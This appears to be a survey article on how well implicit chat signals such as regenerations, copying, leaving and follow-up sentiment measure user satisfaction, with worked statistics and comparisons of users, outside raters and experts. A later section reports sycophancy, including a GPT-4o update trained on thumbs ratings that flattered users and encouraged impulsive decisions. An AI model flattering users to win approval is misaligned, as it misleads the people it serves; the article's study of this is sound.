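# Validity of implicit chat signals as measures of user satisfaction

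## Chat signals, satisfaction judgments and measures of agreement

Implicit chat signals are things people do or write while using a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that may show what they thought of an answer even though nobody asked them. Examples include requesting a second version of the answer, copying a paragraph of it, swearing in response, and closing the window. The software logs these events for nearly every conversation, and companies and researchers use the logs to estimate how satisfied users are. A signal's validity is the degree to which it carries information about what people use it to measure. Testing validity requires comparing the signal with an explicit judgment of the same answer or conversation, and the result depends a good deal on who makes that judgment and how the researcher measures agreement.

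*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real ChatGPT exchange that shows the difficulty of inferring satisfaction from a user's reply. A user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches. ChatGPT wrote one that began "Timekeepers of Innovation", and the user replied "SHORTER". The capitals mean little, because the original request was in capitals too. But the user had also marked the answer as dissatisfying, for a dataset that collects such marks, so in this case the user's opinion is on record.

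Without the mark, the log contains only a one-word message and a conversation one turn longer than before, with no insult or thanks. A stranger could read the message as a complaint or as an ordinary next step in editing a text. The user could instead have pressed the button for a new answer, copied the bio and shortened it by hand, or left and written one without help. Each action would have left a different trace in the log, even though the user's opinion might have been the same.

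### Five signals

Regeneration means asking the assistant, usually with a button, for another answer to the same request. People who don't see the button, or don't like it, can rephrase the request instead. Rephrasing is similar to regeneration, but it appears in the log as a message rather than a click.

Leaving is harder to record because the user just stops writing and the log ends. Good abandonment is leaving without a further action because the need was already met. Other people leave because they have given up, and the log can look the same. Some systems simply assume one explanation. *TRACE* (2026), a method for finding dissatisfied users in the logs of AI agents, puts a session that the user ends abruptly in the same high-confidence class as a thumbs-down.

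Conversation length is the number of messages a user sends before stopping, or sometimes the minutes spent. It applies only to a whole conversation, not to individual answers.

Copying seems to be the most favorable chat signal, and a copy probably does indicate satisfaction, but a missing copy implies very little. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models copying as Y = Y* × T, where Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y* is 1 if the user likes it, and T is 1 if the user takes the trouble to act. In this model, a user who copies an answer must like it, but a user who doesn't copy it may like it and not bother to act. Suppose users like 70 out of 100 answers and copy one in ten of those they like. They copy 7 answers, and they like 63 of the 93 they don't copy.

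Finally, sentiment is the attitude a user expresses in the next message. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied it in the chats of 372 Google developers with an in-house coding assistant. They used a language model to score each message after the first from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive) and assigned the score to the answer just before it. Conversations with only one message therefore had no score and were excluded. This removed about a third of some 6,300 conversations, including every one in which the user read one answer and left.

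Before today's chatbots, Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, listed much the same signals for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa: users cancel a request, talk over the reply, walk away before the end, say "no" or "I said", sound frustrated, or rephrase the request. They also noted that such data scale easily and require no extra effort from users, but are noisy.

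Part of the noise comes from behavior whose meaning changes with the setting. In ordinary web search, a stay of more than 30 seconds on a page is commonly taken as a sign that the page was useful. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines searches where an AI-written summary appears above the results. There, the same click and long stay may mean that the summary left the user's question unanswered, or that it made the user curious about something further. Telling these apart requires looking at the question, the summary and the page as well as the log.

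### Three criteria

To check whether a signal is right, a researcher needs something to compare it with, called a criterion in the measurement literature. There are three candidate criteria for chat assistants, and each measures something different.

An explicit rating is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a score or a survey answer. In their study of AI summaries, Wang and colleagues used a pop-up questionnaire under the summary to ask for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and collected ratings for 6,589 searches from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. Because only the user knows whether an answer met their need, the explicit rating is the natural criterion for satisfaction in the strict sense, though it also reflects the user's moods and rating habits.

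Outside raters judge other people's conversations from transcripts. They can label as many conversations as the budget allows, including those whose users never rated anything, but they have to guess at the user's state of mind, and they fairly often disagree with the user and with each other.

Another criterion is the expert quality judgment, in which a qualified person assesses whether the answer is correct and good, regardless of how the user felt. Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, in *From Metrics to Meaning*, had subject-matter experts rate the answers of an Amazon chatbot on six points, such as whether an answer kept to its sources and whether it covered every part of the question. Experts and users can disagree about an answer. Nam and colleagues mention developers who are annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, and others who are happy with a plausible answer that contains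 a subtle mistake. A signal can therefore be a decent measure of satisfaction but a poor measure of quality, so a study that reports "validity" is incomplete unless it names the criterion.

Satisfaction judgments also differ in scope. A turn-level judgment covers a single answer, while a conversation-level judgment covers the whole exchange. The user with the watch shop disliked one answer but may have left content with the next version. If a researcher compares a turn-level signal (a curt message) with a conversation-level criterion (a survey at the end), some of the disagreement comes from this mismatch and would remain even if the signal perfectly measured satisfaction with the answer before it.

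### Why explicit ratings are not enough

If users rated every answer, nobody would need the signals. They rate very few. Users of the Amazon chatbot rated 58 of 1,413 answers in one month and 212 of 6,616 in the next, according to Zhao and colleagues, which comes to about 3% overall. The Google developers used the thumbs on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. And Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, which is 0.16%. (The three figures don't line up exactly. The last one counts sessions where the others count answers, and it leaves out the likes.)

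Users rarely rate answers because rating interrupts their work and does almost nothing for the task at hand, as both Nam and colleagues and Hong and colleagues point out. Implicit signals require no such interruption, so their coverage, the share of answers or conversations in which they occur, is much higher. In the Google data, about 8% of user messages had a positive or negative tone, thirteen times the rate of thumbs ratings. In the 40,000 sessions with the Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, compared with the 65 dislikes. We can't tell from the count alone how many of the repeated requests came from annoyed users.

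The scarcity of ratings matters more because the people who rate are almost certainly not a representative sample of all users. Of the 270 ratings in the Amazon chatbot, 229 (85%) were negative. By contrast, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, reports a thumbs-up share of 76% for October 2024 and 73% for November. These figures are not a safe basis for comparing satisfaction, because the two products had different users, tasks and interfaces, and users of both chose whether to rate. Zhao and colleagues suspect that people rate mostly when they have a strong reaction. *Who's in Charge?* explicitly warns against comparing rates among the rated conversations with rates in general traffic.

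The shortage also makes the signals harder to test, because comparing a signal with the user's rating requires cases that have both. Nam and colleagues found only 32 turns, out of 36,000, that had both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a message with a clearly positive or negative tone. Researchers who want more data must either interrupt users with a questionnaire, which changes the experience somewhat, or rely on outside raters.

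### Counting agreement

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 answers and a user rating for each. Users rated 140 answers bad and 860 good, so the base rate of dissatisfaction, meaning the share of all answers rated bad, is 14%. The signal is a curt follow-up message, which occurs after 70 of the bad answers and 86 of the good ones.

| | User rated the answer bad | User rated the answer good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
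| Signal present | 70 | 86 | 156 |
| Signal absent | 70 | 774 | 844 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of cases in which signal and rating match, understates how useful the signal is. The signal's accuracy is (70 + 774) / 1,000, or 84.4%. A rule that ignores the signal and always predicts "good" has a higher accuracy, 86%, even though it identifies none of the unhappy users and the signal identifies half of them. Accuracy counts every case equally, and most of the cases are good answers, so a high score depends mainly on not flagging good answers.

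This problem also arises in practice. Hong and colleagues tested whether 26 language models could tell which answers users had liked, using a set that was half good and half bad. DeepSeek V3 recognized 99.7% of the good answers and 11.6% of the bad ones. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized 89.1% and 61.5%, so it would be the better choice for finding unhappy users. But if only 14% of the answers were bad and the recognition rates stayed the same, DeepSeek would have the higher accuracy, 87.4% to 85.2%.

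Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly dissatisfied, here 70 of 156, or 45%. Recall is the share of dissatisfied cases that get a flag, here 70 of 140, or 50%. Whether 45% precision is good depends on how the flags are used. It is three times the base rate, so a product team that reads flagged chats will find far more dissatisfied users than one that reads chats at random. But more than half of the flagged answers satisfied the users who got them, so a team that penalized the model for every flag would penalize good answers more often than bad ones.

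A signal's precision depends on the base rate, the share of answers that users dislike, so it can differ between products even when users behave in the same way. The signal in the example follows half of all bad answers and one in ten good ones. In a product where users dislike only 2% of answers, it produces 10 correct flags and 98 false ones per thousand answers, and its precision drops to 9%. Where users dislike half of all answers, its precision rises to 83%. A precision figure is nearly impossible to interpret without the base rate. Many of the numbers people quote for chat signals come from datasets in which the researchers fixed that rate, often at one half.

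Kappa corrects agreement for chance and is defined as κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). In the example, the signal flags 15.6% of answers and users dislike 14%. If the two were unrelated, 0.156 × 0.14 = 2.2% of answers would be both flagged and disliked, and 0.844 × 0.86 = 72.6% would be neither, for an expected agreement of 74.8%. The observed agreement is 84.4%, so kappa is (0.844 − 0.748) / (1 − 0.748), or about 0.38. Zero is chance and 1 is perfect, so the signal achieves a bit more than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa still depends on the base rate, and the same signal has a kappa of about 0.13 in the product with 2% bad answers.

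Correcting for chance matters most when raw agreement looks respectable. Hong and colleagues asked three customer-service professionals to judge sets of 50 answers, half of which users had liked, and the three matched the users' feedback in 66%, 68% and 74% of cases. Chance agreement on such a set is 50%, so these figures correspond to kappas of 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. It also matters which two labelings a kappa compares. Nam and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 between two raters, who largely agreed on whether a message sounded positive, negative or neutral. That is a good result for labeling tone, but two raters can agree perfectly about tone and both be wrong about what the user thought.

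Many signals come as a score rather than a yes or no, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely the user is to be unhappy. The researcher must then pick a threshold. A strict threshold flags few answers, mostly correctly if the score is good, while a lax one catches more unhappy users but raises more false alarms. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold, and the area under it summarizes this trade-off in one number. A score that ranks answers at random has a precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, so the chance level of this area is the base rate, whereas the chance level of the better-known area under the ROC curve is 50%.

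For the invented signal, the chance level is 14%. The signal is either yes or no, so it has only one useful threshold. Flagging every user with a yes catches 50% of the unhappy users at a precision of 45%. Catching the rest requires flagging everyone, which lowers the precision to 14%. The usual stepwise calculation of the area under the precision-recall curve gives 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 14%, or about 29%.

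In the study that contains the watch-shop chat, Saito and colleagues had 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8%) followed an answer that the user had marked as dissatisfying. The best method they tried for identifying these messages reached an area under the precision-recall curve of about 33%. GPT-5.1, given only the message itself and no labeled examples, reached 26%. Chance on this measure is 17.8%, not 50%, so the best result is nearly twice as good as chance. The signal is real but weak, and most threshold settings that catch a useful number of unhappy users would flag many more contented ones.

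The ROC curve is a poor choice here because it would make the flag look better than it is. It plots recall against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good answers that get a flag. In the invented example, a false-alarm rate of 10% means 86 of the 860 good answers are flagged, so false alarms outnumber hits even though the rate looks low. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that people misread the ROC curve in this way when one class is much larger than the other, and that precision-recall plots avoid the problem.

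Correlation is the last of the common measures. It runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. It suits graded data, such as a sentiment score and a five-point rating, but it can also be computed from yes/no data. For the table above it is (70 × 774 − 86 × 70) / √(156 × 844 × 140 × 860), which is again about 0.38. It is close to kappa here because the signal flags nearly as many answers as users dislike, but the two measures can differ widely. If an outside rater scores every conversation exactly two points below the user, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

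### Noise in the signal and in the criterion

A low correlation between a signal and a rating may mean that the signal has little to do with satisfaction, or that it has a lot to do with satisfaction but one or both measurements are unreliable. For example, someone who likes an answer and gives it a 4 today might have given it a 5 yesterday. If each observed score is treated as a true score plus random error, reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. It is 1 when there is no error and 0 when all the variation is error.

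Random error in either measurement pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect that goes by the name of attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the signal × reliability of the criterion)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the signal has a reliability of 0.8 and the rating has a reliability of 0.5. The square root of 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.63, so the observed correlation would be 0.6 × 0.63, or 0.38. (The match with the 0.38 in the worked example is a coincidence.) With these reliabilities, even a signal that tracked satisfaction perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.63. The reliability of the rating therefore limits the correlation that any signal can show. A researcher who knows both reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of their product.

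When the criterion comes from outside raters, a cheaper remedy is to use more of them. If one rater's judgment has a reliability of 0.5, and the raters err independently, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8. The same signal would then correlate with the criterion at 0.48 instead of 0.38. This remedy doesn't work for a user's own rating, because there is only one user, and their answers to repeated questions would mostly reflect their patience with being asked.

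The correction for attenuation assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which may well be false for chat data. A user in a bad mood may type curtly and also click thumbs-down on an answer that would have been fine on another day. This shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction would inflate it further. It is safest to treat a corrected correlation as conditional on the errors being independent.

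### One answer and an average over many

A signal that is too weak to trust about a single answer can still track an average. The invented signal follows 50% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, so it follows 10% + 40% × b of all answers, where b is the share of bad answers. If a new version of the assistant raises b from 14% to 16%, the signal's rate rises from 15.6% to 16.4%. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this rise can't be distinguished from chance, which moves the figure by about one percentage point in either direction. With 100,000 answers from each version, chance moves it by only about a tenth of a point, so the rise of 0.8 points stands out.

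The signal still misjudges single answers, and more than half of its flags come from happy users who write curtly. But these false flags are about equally common under both versions, so they mostly cancel when a company subtracts one version's figure from the other's. The company can therefore use the signal to judge whether an update pleased people, even though it is far too unreliable to show whether a particular user is unhappy now.

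The errors cancel only as long as their rates stay the same. Suppose the update leaves the share of bad answers at 14% but comes with a new phone app, and people write more tersely on phones. The signal now follows 12% of good answers instead of 10%, which raises its overall rate to 17.3%. An analyst who still uses the old formula will conclude that 18.3% of answers are bad. Collecting more conversations would not remove this error, because it is systematic rather than random.

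Explicit ratings can have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues used two methods to estimate whether an update had improved their chatbot. The direct estimate used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users had volunteered. For the model-based estimate, they fitted a model that predicts these ratings from automatic quality scores and applied it to both rated and unrated answers. Across all questions, the direct estimate was a gain of 0.164 on the paper's rating scale and the model-based estimate was a loss of 0.059, both statistically significant. The researchers attribute the difference to self-selection among the raters and trust the model-based estimate more.

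That may be right, though the second figure has clear weaknesses. The model was trained on data from the same volunteers, and its use depends on the assumption that silent users would respond to quality as the volunteers did. The researchers also compared two successive months, in which the number of questions more than quadrupled, rather than assigning users to versions at random. The direct estimate rests on 134 ratings. More data of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around each estimate, but the two could well still have opposite signs.

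## Users, outside raters and experts as judges

Users, outside raters and experts often disagree about chat answers, so researchers cannot simply test a signal against whichever judgment is cheapest to collect. The size of the disagreement depends on the kind of conversation and on what the raters have to judge. Disagreement also limits how strongly any signal can correlate with the judgment it is tested against.

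### Search conversations rated by users and by strangers

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) made one of the most detailed comparisons in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. They collected 1,131 conversations in Chinese between 51 people looking for information and 25 people acting as a search assistant, because the systems of the time couldn't do this well enough. The users were students and staff at a university who brought their own questions. After each conversation, the user rated every answer and then the whole exchange from 0 to 4, where 3 means satisfied and 4 highly satisfied.

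Nine outside raters, in three groups of three, gave the same two kinds of rating from transcripts. They practiced on five tasks, read each conversation to the end before rating it, and were told to put themselves in the user's place as far as they could.

The raters agreed poorly with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about −0.13 on the five grades, both for whole conversations and for single answers. A value below zero means less agreement than chance would produce. With only two grades, 0–2 against 3–4, kappa rose to 0.17 for conversations and 0.28 for answers. Much of the disagreement was between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied". For example, one rater gives a good answer a 4, and another takes off a point because it is long. This version of kappa treats a one-grade difference the same as a 0 against a 4. On more than 85% of items, however,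 at least two of the three raters gave the same grade and the third was at most one grade away.

When all three raters gave the same grade, it matched the user's grade in 62% of conversations and 71% of answers. Merging the top two grades raises both figures to about 91%. When two raters agreed and the third did not, the majority's grade matched the user's in only 48% of conversations, and the third rater's matched in 37%. Even with the top two grades merged, the third rater matched the user a little over a third of the time. A majority vote, the usual way to combine raters, therefore discards a good deal of information about what the user thought.

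The 91% is also less impressive than it looks. Unanimous cases are presumably the easy ones, and merging the top grades creates one large class in which people will often agree by chance. A more demanding test in the same paper pairs a satisfying and an unsatisfying conversation by the same user and measures how often the satisfying one can be identified. Using the same user removes the difference between generous and strict users, and guessing gets half the pairs right. The raters' original conversation grades were right for 65% of pairs. The median of the user's own ratings of the single answers was right for 86%, although this figure is somewhat inflated because users rated the answers just before they rated the whole conversation.

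Chu and colleagues also report an agreement ratio, the share of cases in which the median of the three raters' grades equals the user's grade. For conversations it was 33% on five grades and 62% with the top two merged; for single answers it was 39% and 68%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because the median is the majority grade whenever two raters agree, and the majority matched the user at least 48% of the time. The agreement ratio probably comes from a harder set of conversations, such as the disputed ones that the raters went back to revise. This may also explain the negative kappas, because removing unanimous cases easily pushes kappa below zero. Excluding the few cases in which all three raters differed, the majority grade should match the user's in between 48% and 62% of conversations on five grades, and between 68% and 91% with the top two merged.

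The researchers had the raters revise their grades in three steps. They first told the raters that they disagreed and asked them to look again, then showed them one another's grades, and finally had each group discuss the conversations. Agreement among the raters on whole conversations, measured by kappa, rose from −0.13 to 0.18, 0.40 and 0.96. Yet the share of conversations in which the raters' grade matched the user's rose by no more than about four percentage points. High agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that their labels reflect the user's opinion, especially if they talked before settling on them.

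To find out why users and raters differed, Chu and colleagues examined 33 conversations in which their ratings differed by two grades or more. The user was harsher in 29 of them and the raters in four. Of those 29 users, eight had complained that answers were too short to be useful, and three that they were too long. Others mentioned slow replies, one-sided or outdated information, or an aggressive tone, and eight gave no reason.

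Outside raters could hardly have noticed some of these faults, because someone reading a finished transcript doesn't have to wait for the reply and can't know how much detail the user needed. So at least where the gaps are large, outside raters mostly err by missing dissatisfaction. This complicates testing a signal meant to find unhappy users. If the signal correctly flags a user whose annoyance doesn't show in the transcript, a test that uses outside ratings as the criterion will count the flag as a false alarm.

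### Closer agreement on voice systems

Studies of voice systems report much closer agreement between users and raters. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, describe a scheme for Alexa called Response Quality, in which a rater listens to the recording and grades each reply from 1 to 5 by how well Alexa understood and carried out the request. A 1 means Alexa didn't understand, a 3 means it did part of the job or explained how to get it done, and a 5 means it did everything efficiently.

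To test the scheme, eight users worked through goals the researchers had set and rated Alexa's replies as they went. Three raters then graded 950 replies. The raters' grades correlated at 0.94 with one another, and their average correlated at 0.76 with the users' ratings. When three novices used the scheme on another 400 turns, their grades correlated at 0.75 with one another.

In an older scheme, Interaction Quality, raters score the conversation so far after each exchange. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, applied it to 200 calls to Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. Every call starts at 5, since raters assume nothing has gone wrong yet, and the guidelines discourage large jumps between exchanges. Three raters reached a kappa of 0.31 and a rank correlation of 0.72, and all three gave different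 scores in 21% of exchanges. Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues (2015) report a kappa of 0.52 on a second set of calls rated with the same guidelines.

The papers on Interaction Quality call the raters experts because they were advanced students who knew something about dialogue systems. But the raters judged how the call was going from the caller's point of view, not whether the bus times were correct. They were outside raters with some training, and their scores are not expert judgments of quality.

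Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared raters' scores with callers' own. In a laboratory, 38 people made 128 calls to the bus service and rated each exchange. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.5 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, and their rank correlation was 0.66. The researchers conclude that raters can replace users for most purposes, since users find rating annoying and raters are cheaper.

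Another result in the same paper suggests that conclusion is too generous. The researchers trained programs to predict the callers' ratings from the call logs. The best program trained on callers' ratings recognized the five grades with an average recall of 50%, where chance is 20%. Programs trained on the raters' scores reached at most 35%. The raters' scores were usable for estimating a rough trend in callers' ratings, but poor for predicting the grade a particular caller would give.

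Bodigutla and colleagues also tried Interaction Quality on Alexa, where it did much worse than on the bus line. The raters' scores correlated at only 0.20 with one another and 0.32 with the users' ratings. (*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report of the study, gives 0.26 and 0.36.) Interaction Quality is a running score, so it should start afresh when the user turns to something unrelated. Alexa users switch from music to their calendar in seconds, and the raters could not agree on where a new goal began (kappa 0.16).

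| Scheme and study | What people rated | Agreement among raters | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, Chu and colleagues | Whole search conversations | Kappa −0.13 on five grades, 0.17 on two | Same grade in 62% of cases when raters were unanimous, 48% when two of three agreed |
| Response Quality, Bodigutla and colleagues | Single Alexa replies | Correlation 0.94 | Correlation 0.76 |
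| Interaction Quality, Bodigutla and colleagues | Alexa conversation so far | Correlation 0.20 | Correlation 0.32 |
| Interaction Quality, Schmitt and colleagues (raters) and Ultes and colleagues (users) | Bus-information call so far | Kappa 0.31, correlation 0.72 | Kappa 0.5, correlation 0.66 |

Most of the contrast with the Chinese study probably comes from the kinds of requests users made. When someone tells Alexa to cancel an appointment and it apologizes for not knowing how, any listener can tell that it failed. But whether a few paragraphs about a medical or legal question are enough depends on what the user already knew and wanted to do next. The Alexa users were also working toward goals set by the researchers, not needs of their own, so there was little an outside rater could miss.

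The studies also used different statistics. Chu and colleagues counted exact matches, while the voice studies relied mainly on correlations, which don't change if one group is stricter by a constant amount. On the bus line, both callers and raters had to start every call at 5. If calls tend to get worse as they go on, both sets of scores will fall, which raises the correlation even if callers and raters disagree about which exchange caused the problem.

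The Response Quality raters had another advantage because their instructions told them to use the user's next message, such as a rephrased request or an expression of frustration, as evidence about the previous reply. This is sensible if the aim is to guess what the user thought, but it makes the labels a dubious criterion for testing those same signals. If raters mark a reply down because the user rephrased the request, a finding that rephrasing predicts low Response Quality partly reflects the rating instructions.

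Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2012), in *Towards Quality-Adaptive Spoken Dialogue Management*, count it as a strength that trained raters ignore things such as the sound of the synthetic voice, which makes their labels more consistent. This does help engineers who want to repair the dialogue. But a caller who can't stand the voice is less satisfied, so the labels become more reliable partly because they measure something other than satisfaction.

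Agreement for present-day chat assistants seems to fall between the levels found in the Chinese search study and for the voice systems, judging by Hong and colleagues' study. Its customer-service professionals reached kappas of 0.32 to 0.48, though only on answers for which users had left feedback.

Even a correlation of 0.66 between raters and users leaves a lot open. Suppose a signal correlates at 0.5 with the raters' scores. If the signal is related to the user's opinion only through what the raters can see, its correlation with the user's rating is 0.5 × 0.66, or 0.33. But a signal may also pick up annoyance that raters miss, or respond to things that only raters care about. The arithmetic of correlations requires only that

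r(signal, user) lies within 0.5 × 0.66 ± √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.66²)),

which is anywhere from −0.32 to 0.98. Values near the ends are implausible in practice. Still, a respectable correlation with outside raters doesn't by itself establish even that a signal points the right way for users.

### Who rates, and how generously

The user's own rating avoids the guesswork, but researchers usually have it only for people who chose to give it. These ratings are very likely "missing not at random", meaning that the chance a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been, even after accounting for everything else on record.

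A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let k be how many times as likely a dissatisfied user is to leave a rating as a satisfied one. Then

odds of a negative rating among those who rate = k × odds of dissatisfaction among all users.

The Amazon chatbot received 229 negative and 41 positive ratings, a ratio of 5.6 to 1. If happy and unhappy users are equally likely to rate (k = 1), 85% of all answers disappointed their users. If unhappy users are 10 times as likely to rate (k = 10), the share is 36%, and if they are 34 times as likely (k = 34), it is 14%. The correct k can't be determined from the ratings, because it depends on the opinions of people who didn't rate.

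Selection can also make a signal look better or worse in a test than it is. If people rate mainly when they are delighted or furious, the rated answers will include few lukewarm cases, which are hard for any signal to classify, so the signal will look more accurate on rated answers than it would on the rest. But if users who click thumbs-down see no need to complain in words as well, complaints will seldom coincide with ratings and will look like a worse signal than they are.

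Researchers can avoid most of this by asking everyone for a rating, which usually means paying them. But paid participants give very high ratings. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, chat with one of six language models about whatever they liked. An automated interviewer called CLUE then asked how the chat had gone, followed up on their answers, and requested a score from 1 to 5. After the researchers filtered out poor-quality sessions, 1,206 remained.

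The average score was 4.58, but participants were much less enthusiastic in their own words. Another language model graded their comments as 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good). Comments on general impressions averaged 1.97, and comments on whether the model had met the participant's needs averaged 2.29.

Leniency alone would have little effect on a test of a signal, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlations unchanged unless scores reach the top of the scale. The weak correlation between the scores and the comments is more serious. The six models also ranked differently on the two measures. Meta's LLaMA had the highest average score, 4.71, but the second-lowest general impression, 1.80. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest average score, 4.38, but the second-highest general impression, 2.06.

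The correlation is weak partly because scores that are nearly always 4 or 5 leave little variation to correlate with anything. Liu and colleagues treat the interviews as closer to what people really think, which may be right, but the interviewer asked what could be better, and that invites criticism. The automatic grading was also imperfect. For general impressions, it correlated at 0.77 with human grading of the same comments. Participants needed a 99% approval rate from earlier jobs, which may have selected for people who are careful not to displease. A 5 from a paid participant therefore seems to carry very little information, and a 3 probably carries more.

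### Approval and expert quality

Even if every user gave a sincere rating, the ratings would measure approval, which can differ from quality. The best-studied cause of this difference is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, in which participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than that of other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that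 it had understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. At least some users therefore seem to know that they are choosing company over advice, a distinction that a thumbs-up button doesn't record.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both the accuracy and the appeal of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be mildly agreeable, and one to be strongly agreeable, while the fourth was given no particular instructions. When they asked factual questions and repeatedly challenged the answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6%, and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%. About 400 people used the four versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written.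 They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

This doesn't show that users preferred wrong answers, because the factual questions were a separate test and a debate about a four-day working week has no correct answer. The accuracy-first version may just have been less pleasant to argue with. More flattery didn't bring more approval either, since users rated the two agreeable versions about the same as the uninstructed one. The uninstructed version was already quite agreeable, and took the user's side 71.7% of the time on one benchmark of contested opinions. In the writing task, where the result could be measured, the finished emails were of similar quality whichever version people had used, even though the satisfaction ratings differed.

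Users sometimes miss differences in quality that have nothing to do with flattery. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers chatbot answers to questions about abuse through technology, such as a partner secretly tracking someone's phone. Experts labeled the answers as perfect or imperfect, and participants rated how confident they felt about the answers and how hard the answers were to follow. The participants' ratings did not differ significantly between perfect and imperfect answers, though this doesn't prove that there was no difference. They did rate one chatbot as clearly worse and harder to follow than two others, so they were not clicking at random. Participants apparently had more trouble judging whether an answer was right than whether it was clear.

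People without training can also miss a fault when they judge somebody else's conversation. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, generated replies to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Some replies only comforted the writer, and others also endorsed the writer's view of who was to blame, which may make a conflict worse. Clinically trained raters marked the endorsing replies. A majority of untrained raters caught 60% of the replies that both clinical raters had marked, and wrongly flagged 14% of the rest. The untrained raters also found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as replies in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies endorsed the writer's view more. These raters had not written the posts, so the result applies more directly to outside raters than to users. Users who want to hear that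 the other person was wrong could well be worse at noticing the endorsement.

OpenAI ran into the same problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, but some of the company's expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The model turned out to flatter people, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later.

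In the post, OpenAI gives no figures and blames a combination of changes, not the thumbs ratings alone. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful, because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user may give it for a correct answer or for a pleasing one. This ambiguity matters more in training than in a survey, because the model learns to produce whatever gets a thumbs-up.

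Outside judges can also err in the other direction, by preferring an answer that serves the user less well. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a language model rewrote answers that users had complained about, sometimes with access to the complaint and sometimes without it. The rewrites made without the complaint fixed the problem less often, yet another language model acting as judge preferred them in most of the comparisons. This result may not carry over to people, but a human expert who sees only the question and the answer also doesn't know what this user wanted and didn't get.

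## Sentiment and complaints in the user's next message

Users often react to an answer in their next message, for example by thanking the assistant, complaining or correcting a mistake. Researchers and companies treat this message as a rating of that answer. A program, now usually a language model, reads the message and assigns a label such as good, bad or unknown. An analyst then counts the labels or averages them into a score.

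*Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on training a small language model on its users' reactions, gives the instructions for a program that turns those reactions into scores. In one version, the program chooses from 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (needs adjusting), 0 (wrong) and "null" for an unclear reaction. In another, it answers two questions, whether the reaction is a clear verdict and what the score should be assuming it is.

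The first question matters a great deal because most messages don't evaluate the previous answer. A user who moves on to the next task in a neutral tone gives the program nothing to score, and the last answer in every conversation gets no reply at all. In the Google data that Nam and colleagues studied, about 6,300 of the 36,000 answers (17%) are final answers. These may well be the most interesting ones, because the user decided to stop after them.

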